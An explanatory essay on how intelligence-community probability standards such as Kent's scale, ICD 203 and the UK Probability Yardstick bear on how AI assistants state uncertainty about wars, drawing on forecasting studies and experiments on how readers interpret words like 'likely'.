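# What intelligence analytic standards imply for how AI assistants express uncertainty about conflict

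## What is an assistant being asked when someone asks whether a war will start?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether one country will attack another, whether a conflict will spread, and when it will end. Intelligence services have answered such questions in writing since the early 1950s, and some have rules for doing so. The main one in the United States is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets out how analysts should express the likelihood of an event and the strength of the grounds for their judgment. Whether such rules would suit an assistant's answers depends first on what the person is asking.

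### Which act, by when, on whose evidence

The verb in "Will A attack B?" can be ambiguous in ways that become clear only after something happens. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that killed 75 people. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, had bet millions of dollars on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela. Quartz reported that the company ruled the raid did not count, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". If an assistant had told a user in December that an invasion was unlikely, the user could fairly have judged that answer right or wrong, depending on what they took "invasion" to mean.

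"War" is harder still to define. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 5 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said "We are not at war", and on March 7 President Trump said "We're winning the war by a lot". FactCheck.org, in *Is the U.S. at 'War'?* (2026), collected the competing definitions. The US Constitution gives Congress alone the power to declare war, and Congress had not done so. The Associated Press adopted the word on March 1 because of the scope and intensity of the fighting. The Correlates of War project, an academic dataset that goes back to 1816, requires 1,000 deaths among the combatants' armed forces. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) requires only 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year for a state-based "armed conflict". The choice of word changes the count considerably. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts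 between states* (2026) gives 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, of which 13 were wars.

It can be just as unclear whether a war has ended. On May 1 Trump wrote to Johnson that the hostilities with Iran had "terminated", but he did not rule out further military action (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Six weeks later, a $345 million Polymarket contract on an Iran peace deal was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as the "permanent" peace specified in the contract's terms (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026).

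The answer also depends on the deadline in the question. Verma (2026) reported in *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran* that on January 5, 2026, Polymarket traders priced a US strike on Iran at 18% by January 31, 28% by the end of March and 35% by June 30. The strikes came on February 28, so "yes" was wrong for the January deadline and right for the other two.

After an event, someone also has to say what happened. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported in March 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit an open area and injured nobody. His report could swing a $14 million Polymarket bet on whether Iran would strike Israel on March 10, because the rules, reproduced in Slashdot's *Polymarket Gamblers Threaten To Kill Journalist Over Iran Missile Story*, excluded any missile that Israel intercepted, wherever it came down. According to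 Fox News, people messaged Fabian to get him to call the object "an interceptor fragment" instead. Some threatened to kill him, as Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*.

Forecasters handle this by writing down a time window and *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide whether the event has occurred. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 such questions. One was whether a NATO member's military would shoot down at least one Russian drone over NATO territory between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The wording specifies the actor, the act, the place and the dates. Even carefully worded questions sometimes fail. Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose questions people write and vet, has historically annulled about 8% of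 its questions.

Someone asking an assistant usually supplies none of this. Without an end date, a "no" can never be confirmed, because the attack could still come later. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) faced this problem in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, where they asked several models 42 questions about the Iran war in its first weeks. Some of the events they asked about had not happened yet. For every question, they allowed at least one week for the event to occur. They defend this window as practical and transparent but don't claim it is the correct one.

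### Fact, disputed fact, forecast

Suppose an assistant replies, "With two carriers in position and the talks collapsing, a strike is likely this month." The sentence makes three claims, but "likely" hedges only the forecast of a strike. The other two claims are about the present. The carriers' position is an established fact if enough independent observers have seen them there, while whether the talks are collapsing is disputed.

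Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's estimating office, drew this distinction in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which is still the usual starting point on the subject. His example is an officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer first says that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is knowable, and the people who run the airfield know it, but the officer is inferring it from the parked aircraft and the look of the support area. Last, he says that the other country will probably lengthen the runway some day. Kent called this "literally unknowable" because the country's leaders may not have decided yet.

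A reader can check an established fact against the record. Better evidence could settle a disputed fact today, if anyone had it. Only later events can settle a forecast. But the line between disputed facts and forecasts can shift. Once a leader has secretly ordered an attack, whether a war will start is partly a question about an order that already exists, though outsiders don't know about it.

Li and colleagues questioned models on the eve of the war. They supplied news reports of a very large US deployment and of what Omani mediators called "significant progress" in talks in Geneva. All the models treated strikes as a serious prospect. When asked next whether Washington might prefer sanctions and diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash relied on the reports of progress and interpreted the build-up as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability, reasoning that a force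 of that size creates its own pressure to act. Much of the difference between their forecasts came from disagreement about the present situation, which percentages alone would have hidden.

### What a probability of war means

The probability that a particular war will start is a *degree of belief* rather than a frequency like a die's, because that war happens at most once. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this idea exact by treating a probability as a price. Someone who gives an attack a 70% probability should accept 70 cents as the fair price, buying or selling, of a ticket that pays a dollar if the attack comes. De Finetti proved that a set of such prices is coherent (fits some possible distribution of probabilities) exactly when nobody can combine bets at those prices into a guaranteed profit, which gamblers call a Dutch book. So someone who gives a first strike 18% by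 the end of January and 28% by the end of March has implicitly given 10% to a first strike in February or March.

A person can be coherent and still be certain that no war will ever start again. *Calibration* is a further requirement that forecasts match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A single war isn't enough to judge whether a forecaster is calibrated, and it takes a great many resolved questions to tell whether the events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time or only 60%.

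The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70% that A will attack B:

A attacks: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09  
A does not attack: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, so that is roughly the score of someone who knows nothing.

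A forecaster can usually do better than that by knowing the *base rate*, which is how often that kind of event occurs. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 29% resolved "yes". A forecaster who answered 29% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.21, but would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The best model in the study scored 0.134, even though all the models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", with average forecasts of 37% to 42%. To be useful, a forecaster must not only be calibrated but also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

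The base rate for war depends heavily on which cases are compared. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so roughly one pair in 2,300 was fighting that year. Even fewer began fighting that year, because some of the conflicts, such as Russia's with Ukraine, were already years old. But people usually ask an assistant about a particular pair because troops are moving, so the relevant base rate is how often such a build-up ends in an attack. That rate is much higher but also much less certain, because somebody has to decide which past build-ups resemble the current one.

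### Too sharp and too vague

*False precision* means stating a probability, date or figure more finely than the evidence or the forecaster's skill supports. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns to four decimal places. In one bad case, the answers were 0.4000 that a return would land in one range, 0.3833 that it would land in the next, and 0.8167 that it would land in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, about three percentage points less than the third number, which they should equal, so the third and fourth decimals meant nothing. For the model they studied most closely, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the typical inconsistency was far smaller, but it grew when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as that their phone battery was at 70%. These forecasts were about stock returns, not wars, and the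 result shows only that models can easily produce more digits than their estimates support.

Kent had found the same false precision in a scale meant for human analysts. His first table of probability terms had eleven grades, and he threw it out because the distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the data behind them.

Kent was harder on the opposite fault, wording so vague that no outcome could contradict it. "A may well attack B" is consistent with both an attack and a year of peace. He complained that "may well" and "distinctly possible" let a writer hint at odds without committing to any. In a ten-horse race, he pointed out, any horse may possibly win, even one with three legs. He still accepted a plain "possible" for a very important event whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. The word then works as a warning to plan for the event, provided the writer hasn't already used it for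 trivial ones.

### How an assistant comes to write "65%"

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities for what might come next. It produces a "65%" in the same way as the words around it. The model may first work through base rates or run a calculation, but it doesn't have to. Often a web search comes first. In Bosse and colleagues' system, an agent collected evidence from the web, and then a single call to a model turned that evidence into a number. Li and colleagues pasted in up to 480,000 characters of raw news, asked their question, and told the model to give a probability at the end. Some replies stated the probability so loosely that two researchers had to read every reply to extract it. If the material includes a betting price, the number may be largely that price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models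 stayed close to market prices they could see, while giving less extreme probabilities. The number probably also reflects a habit of rounding, so readers shouldn't make much of the difference between 65% and 63%. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when models without web search divided up an investment portfolio, 89% to 100% of their percentages were multiples of five.

The number is not arbitrary, though. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it rated its own answers to trivia questions. They found an assessment of the answer in that state just after the answer, before the model had to give a rating. When they copied the state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell. That state also contained information beyond the token probabilities.

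In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. They scored between 0.51 and 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The finding may not carry over to forecasts, because these questions had known answers and a forecast's answer is itself a probability. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a confident tone about a coming war means the forecast is likely to be right.

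### Why intelligence analysis is a fair comparison

Weather forecasters also state probabilities, but they have far better records to learn from, and nobody is trying to deceive them. Kent described the analyst's world as one of secret agreements and "skillfully planned deceptions", in which the other side guards the most important facts hardest. An assistant answering a question about war relies on what becomes public: official statements, leaks, anonymous briefings, and reports of progress in talks that may be sincere or may be cover. It has less evidence than an analyst with satellite photographs, and the same people are trying to mislead.

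People also act on the answers. Kent's readers made policy, and could prepare for an attack or ignore one because of an estimate. An assistant's readers may cancel a flight, leave a city or place a bet.

The main difference is who those readers are. The National Intelligence Estimates that Kent worked on, the US agencies' joint judgments, went to senior officials who read such papers as part of their job and could ask the drafters what they had meant. An assistant may get the same question about Iran from a student, a soldier's mother, a diplomat or a trader who has bet on March 10, and it often can't tell which, or what that person will take "likely" to mean.

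## What do intelligence standards require, and why were they written?

The American rules go back to a misunderstanding about how likely a war was. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on the chance of a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that the preparations of the Soviet satellite states made an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

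Kent then put the same question to the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had reviewed and approved the text. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. Kent found this more disturbing than the conversation with the State Department, because the members had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they understood it differently. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered how many of the others had the same flaw.

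The invasion never came, so the Board member who put the odds at 20% would have a Brier score of 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the member at 80% 0.64. One event can't show whose odds were sound, but numerical forecasts can be scored and added to a track record, which isn't possible with "a serious possibility".

### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer who also sat on the Board, set out to match words to odds. Their first rule was that "possible" must never take a modifier, which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility" and "barely possible". For events whose odds they could estimate, they drew up a table with five grades between impossibility and certainty, each with a margin. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Kent also wanted readers to notice the chance that an event judged unlikely would still happen. If an estimate called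 it unlikely that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still roughly a one-in-four chance that he would try.

Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers also take only a general sense from the words, so an analyst who picks each word from a table may get no more across to them than one who doesn't. Kent granted the point: "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." Later experiments partly support the poets' view, since people often interpret the words in their own way even with an official table in front of them.

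The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves about what words meant. Aerial photo interpreters called a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives, which is close to what Kent meant by "probable".

Kent's readers also made it hard for analysts to admit ignorance. By convention, they could not write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, officials asked what they were being paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. So the analysts looked for ways to answer while stating their reservations prominently. When they had to make tables of how another country might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that didn't exist yet, they printed a red warning across them in case someone separated the tables from the text. A screenshot of an assistant's answer can just as easily separate a percentage from its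 caveats.

### The Pentagon tries percentages

Kent gave up on getting his table into every estimate, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, printed it inside the covers of its own estimates. General Daniel Graham, the agency's director until the end of 1975, had worked under Kent. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that Graham and General Samuel Wilson, who became director in May 1976, were frustrated with the usual terms and thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too. The strongest pressure came from Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, who had complained repeatedly about vague phrases such as "hostilities possibly will".

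In January 1976 the agency began to put percentages into some of its reports to show how likely a judgment was to be right. It also added a letter, A, B or C, to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of them favored the percentages, which they said raised their confidence in the agency's judgments. Few liked the letters. In July the agency extended the percentages to every major judgment in one of its main series, the Defense Intelligence Notices, and dropped the letters.

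Five in six readers didn't answer the survey, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. Their greater confidence in the agency also isn't evidence that they understood its forecasts better or that the forecasts were good.

The practice continued at least until August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no document that explains why it stopped, but its sponsors had left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, General Eugene Tighe, had already expressed doubt that analysts could quantify uncertainty or that doing so would be useful. There was little demand from elsewhere. In April 1977 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reported on interviews with 97 producers and readers of estimates. They seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that the words didn't mean the same thing to everyone.

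Analysts who took part worried that readers would take a percentage based on a hunch as more precise than it was. Don Mathis, an analyst of the period, blamed the trial's problems on insufficient training and the agency's failure to keep consistent track of which judgments had proved accurate. The lack of a consistent record was more damaging because it kept the agency from learning whether its analysts were calibrated, which was the main benefit percentages could have offered. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether numbers work, since they lost their backers before anyone had properly checked them.

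### From Iraq to a directive

Most estimates went on using words for the next quarter of a century. The agencies then failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and wrongly judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had active programs for weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. The act also required checks on whether their reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments", separate intelligence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

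In March 2005, a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgments or the assumptions behind them. It called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. The National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, soon began to include a box in them explaining its language. The box ranked terms for likelihood from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no percentages.

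The Director of National Intelligence issued the first ICD 203 on June 21, 2007, according to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. ODNI staff drafted detailed rules on uncertainty in 2007 and 2008 but never got them approved. The revision that Director James Clapper signed on January 2, 2015, added the percentages, in a table that Marchio, writing while it was still a proposal, called an adaptation of Kent's. Two sets of technical amendments since then have changed how analysts' complaints about standards are handled and required annual training, but have not changed the nine standards or the table. ODNI lists the Director's latest approval of the standards as June 2023.

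Some critics doubt that loose analysis caused the failures. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman review these critics in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, and many of them put most of the blame on policymakers. One example is "Curve Ball", the source behind much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. When an American official who had met him raised doubts, a senior member of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said", so better wording would not have changed the outcome. Other critics say the standards are common sense that analysts already followed.

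The first objection is a good reason not to expect ICD 203 to prevent another intelligence failure like the one over Iraq. It is a weaker objection to the rules on wording, because the State Department's planners in 1951 misread the odds in the estimate even though they were willing readers who had studied it closely.

### What ICD 203 requires

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), asks analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, and to use all available sources. It then sets nine "tradecraft standards". In brief, analysts should:

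1. describe how good their sources, data and methods are;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments;
3. keep the underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
5. be relevant to the reader and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message first;
7. explain whether and why a judgment has changed since the last report;
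8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visuals where they help.

Several of these standards apply directly to forecasts of war. Under the first, analysts should consider how old their information is and whether the other side may be deceiving them. The fourth applies especially when an unlikely event would have large consequences. Under the eighth, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should address the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect.

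The second standard contains the scale. To express likelihood in words, an analyst must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
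| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Neighboring bands share an edge, so a forecast of exactly 20% could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The width of the bands is a larger limitation. Under ICD 203, Polymarket's 18% chance of a US strike on Iran by the end of January becomes "very unlikely", while its 28% for the end of March and 35% for the end of June both become "unlikely". A reader who had seen only the word for March might well have felt misled when the strikes came, even though 28% is more than one chance in four. Kent had already noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" or "unlikely" would sound much more dismissive than the analyst intended.

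The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. A reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference that isn't there. Analysts who do mix them must include a note that the terms mean the same thing.

The standards also distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. An analyst who states confidence as a level, such as "high confidence", must not give a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, and a reader could take it to mean that an attack is very likely. An analyst could instead write, "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate, because most of the reporting comes from one side."

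The "because" meets another part of the same standard, which says analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as thin or outdated information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the question, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. If the whole argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were false. Where appropriate, they should also identify *indicators*, observable developments that would change the judgment. For an expected attack, those might include field hospitals moving towards the border or troops returning to barracks.

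In the nine standards, ODNI uses "must" only for the rules about wording. It uses "should", often softened by "as appropriate", for everything about explaining a judgment. An analyst who writes "likely" for a 70% chance and gives no reasons has therefore followed the mandatory rules but failed to serve most of the standards' purpose.

### The British and NATO scales

Britain also tightened its rules on uncertainty, and its official inquiry into the Iraq war recommended that analysts be explicit about how likely events are. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, maintains a scale of probability terms called the Probability Yardstick. PHIA asks analysts to explain any probability terms they use that aren't on the scale, to make the quality of their information and analysis explicit, and to give indicators where appropriate. Defence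 Intelligence, the military intelligence organisation, has also used terms from the scale, such as "realistic possibility", in its public posts on Russia's war in Ukraine, and has published an explanation of them for general readers.

The table compares the Yardstick, as set out in the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, with NATO's 2016 scale and Kent's original. The British figures are approximate.

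| UK yardstick | NATO (2016) | Kent (1964) |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance: above 0 to 5% | highly unlikely: under 10% | almost certainly not: 2–12% |
| highly unlikely: 10–20% | | |
| unlikely: 25–35% | unlikely: 10–40% | probably not: 20–40% |
| realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | even chance: 40–60% | chances about even: 40–60% |
| likely or probable: 55–75% | likely: 60–90% | probable: 63–87% |
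| highly likely: 80–90% | | |
| almost certain: 95% to under 100% | highly likely: over 90% | almost certain: 87–99% |

The Yardstick has gaps of about five percentage points between its bands. The gaps save analysts from arguing over which of two terms fits 22%, but an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it. The Yardstick also has no term for an even chance, because 50% falls into one of the gaps. The term just below 50% is "realistic possibility". Kent wanted to ban phrases of this kind, though the Yardstick does attach a range to it.

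Official scales use different terms for the same probability. An 85% chance of an attack is "very likely" on the American scale, "highly likely" on the British one and "likely" on NATO's. A 58% chance is "likely" on the American and British scales but "even chance" on NATO's. Knowing that a writer follows an official scale doesn't help much without knowing which one. Language models have presumably learned from documents that use each of these scales, but mostly from text that uses none of them.

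### Can people apply the standards consistently?

ODNI has evaluators grade finished reports against ICD 203, using a 26-page rating scale. If two evaluators grade the same report differently, the standards may be too vague to enforce. Marcoci and colleagues published the first test of this in 2018. They asked 41 postgraduate students to grade 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. Three students graded each report, and their only training was about half an hour to read the scale. Their agreement was 0.29 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.40 counts as poor. When the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to presentation, agreement fell to zero.

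In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups, agreeing on grades for a practice report. Agreement among three graders then rose to 0.61, which counts as good. The correlation between the students' grades and those of experienced evaluators also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61. Practice helped the students agree on how well a report expressed uncertainty, but they still disagreed considerably about its sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgments.

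The improvement is uncertain. Only ten reports had three graders, and the 95% confidence interval for their agreement ran from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had chosen the reports on which the first students agreed least, so some improvement was likely on a second try anyway. Students who had practiced together also graded the same report, so they may have learned to agree with one another without getting closer to what ODNI meant.

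*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study that avoids most of these problems. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained together for two hours, and each then graded the same 64 reports. The reliability of a single grader was poor, at 0.37. Averaging three graders raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. Leaving out the standard on visuals raised the figure for three graders to 0.76. The graders also complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. One objected that a report could state a probability with no explanation and earn a "fair", while a report that gave an incorrect explanation lost marks. A scale that works this way discourages the explanations that the second standard requires.

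Van Gelder, a member of the same research project, points out that the official process already involves three people, with two evaluators agreeing on a grade and a third checking it. This makes him cautiously optimistic about consistency. He worries more that a tired evaluator will reward the appearance of good analysis, for example by giving credit for a section on assumptions without working out whether those are the assumptions that matter. Software that checked an assistant's answers for approved terms and a list of indicators could make the same mistake much faster.

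Even if evaluators graded consistently, that would not show that the standards improve forecasts. The eighth standard covers accuracy, but its three grades, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how firmly the analyst has committed to a judgment. An evaluator can award them years before anyone knows the outcome. The historian Richard Immerman has mentioned a small set of studies in which good tradecraft was associated with accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to them and left the question open. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, are more skeptical. They argue that the agencies' norms came from the common sense of prestigious insiders rather than systematic testing, and that some current practices could be making analysis worse. They present this as a set of hypotheses, drawn from research on judgment,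 for the agencies to test.

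## What do readers understand by words such as "likely"?

Kent had only a handful of colleagues on the Board to question in 1951. In 1964, the year his essay appeared, Wark tested "serious possibility" and 40 other expressions on a much larger group in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He sent a questionnaire to US intelligence offices and a shorter one to policy staff at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who replied chose a percentage for each expression, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers were within ten percentage points of the most common one.

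The table gives the most common answer for some of the expressions, with the share of answers within ten points of it in brackets.

| Expression | Analysts | Policy officers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% (99%) | 90% (94%) |
| probably | 75% (90%) | 70% (86%) |
| unlikely | 20% (80%) | 20% (79%) |
| believe | 70% (55%) | 70% (54%) |
| serious possibility | 60% (49%) | 70% (55%) |
| possibly | 50% (53%) | 50% (51%) |

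"Probably" and "unlikely" passed the test, and so did "likely", which Wark asked only the analysts about. "Serious possibility" still had no agreed meaning thirteen years after the Yugoslav estimate, and analysts' answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. The 50% for "possibly" is partly an artifact, because when someone marked several percentages, Wark recorded the average. An analyst who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as 50%.

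The test was also lenient, since a policy officer who took "probably" to mean 60% and one who took it to mean 80% both counted towards the consensus. Policy officers tended to take strong words as less certain than analysts did. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

Wark showed analysts a sentence about North Korea's respect for US power, which ended "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". He then asked how probable the sentence made it that North Korea would keep provoking the South. Wark later conceded that the question didn't follow from the sentence, but many analysts answered it anyway, with figures from 5% to 95%. Someone who asks an assistant about an invasion and gets a careful sentence about a government's "attitude" may well infer a probability of invasion that the sentence doesn't state.

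Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, describes a smaller test in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (1999). Twenty-three NATO military officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, read sentences that were identical except for the probability expression, such as "highly unlikely", and wrote down the percentage each one conveyed. They broadly agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about the other expressions. The sample is too small to measure the spread precisely, but experience with intelligence reports had not led these officers to read most of the expressions the same way.

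Analysts can misunderstand each other too. Heuer tells of an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "is holding but could be broken within a week". Asked for a number, the analyst said he had meant about a 30% chance that it would break. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article put the chance at about 80%, and until then both had thought they agreed. Analysts can also think they disagree more than they do. Heuer spent months arguing with a colleague over whether a source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control. When they exchanged numbers, each had meant that his own view had at least a 51% chance of being right.

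Interpretations of these words look more consistent when averaged. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average interpretations of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, although "possible" meant distinctly different things to different people. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean about 85%. Both figures fall within the ICD 203 bands for those words.

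But an average is little help to the person reading one answer. The average for the two Board members who meant 20% and 80% by "a serious possibility" is 50%, which neither of them meant. Stable averages show that a scale's words can be given sensible numbers, but a particular reader may still have different numbers in mind.

### What a published scale achieves

The best-studied scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. In its reports "very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some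 people had no guide to what the words meant, some could open one by clicking a button, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

Among participants who saw no numerical range in the sentence, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's ceiling for the term and no lower than the median for "unlikely". When the sentence included a range, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

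The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. The researchers had rewritten four of them to get enough examples of the negative words, and in one it was now "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. A participant who lost track of the negatives could easily have given a high number. Still, a much larger survey had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample people took the words to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When readers had the key available, 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" fell inside the official range. Printing the range beside the word roughly doubled those figures, to 32% and 37%. The gains for "unlikely" and "likely" were smaller, from 37% to 43% and from 38% to 48%.

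*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how closely readers' understanding of probability terms matches ICD 203. The participants were 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability the writer meant. The study measured how often the best estimate fell inside the official band, and how far the participant's range overlapped with it. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shares ten points with the official 5–20%. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

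| Where readers could find the official range | Best estimates inside the band | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 59% | 32% |
| in a table behind a link | 64% | 39% |
| in a box that appeared on hovering over the word | 65% | 40% |
| in brackets beside the word | 82% | 66% |

The link and the hover box did little because most people didn't use them much. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, typically for two of the eight statements. Even among people who clicked, the average overlap was 44%. In an earlier survey that Wintle and colleagues summarize, 19% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges when people had the IPCC's key available, compared with 21% when they didn't.

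So an assistant that follows ICD 203 without telling its users leaves them in the position of the first group, with about a two-in-five chance that their best estimate falls outside the intended band. A page of definitions on the company's website would probably help very little. Putting the number in parentheses after the phrase, as Heuer had already recommended, was the only format in the experiment that made a large difference.

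The participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they may have read more carefully than someone checking a phone for news of an attack. The task tested whether they could work out what the authors meant, not whether they would remember it the next day or act on it. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside the official range, even though it was printed in front of them. People who did better on a short numeracy test stayed somewhat closer to the official ranges, but the correlation was only 0.25.

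Writers can also print a narrower range than the scale allows. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, some people saw a five-point range beside "very likely" instead of the IPCC's full ten points. The range of probabilities they thought the authors might mean also shrank, from 23 points to 11. An assistant with grounds for 60–70% can therefore print "likely (60–70%)" instead of "likely (55–80%)".

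### How the event changes the word

The same word can suggest different probabilities for different events. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave students pairs of similar forecasts about events that another group had judged more common or less common. The students assigned much higher probabilities to words like "possible" and "usually" when the event was common. Professional weather forecasters showed the same effect when they judged medical forecasts, even though they use probability words in their work.

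These experiments suggest that readers will take "renewed fighting is possible" to mean a higher probability for India and Pakistan than for Norway and Sweden. Nobody in the experiments read about wars, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, readers will count the rarity of war twice. An assistant that says "likely" should already have allowed for how rarely countries go to war, and a reader who infers a lower probability because wars are rare makes the same allowance again.

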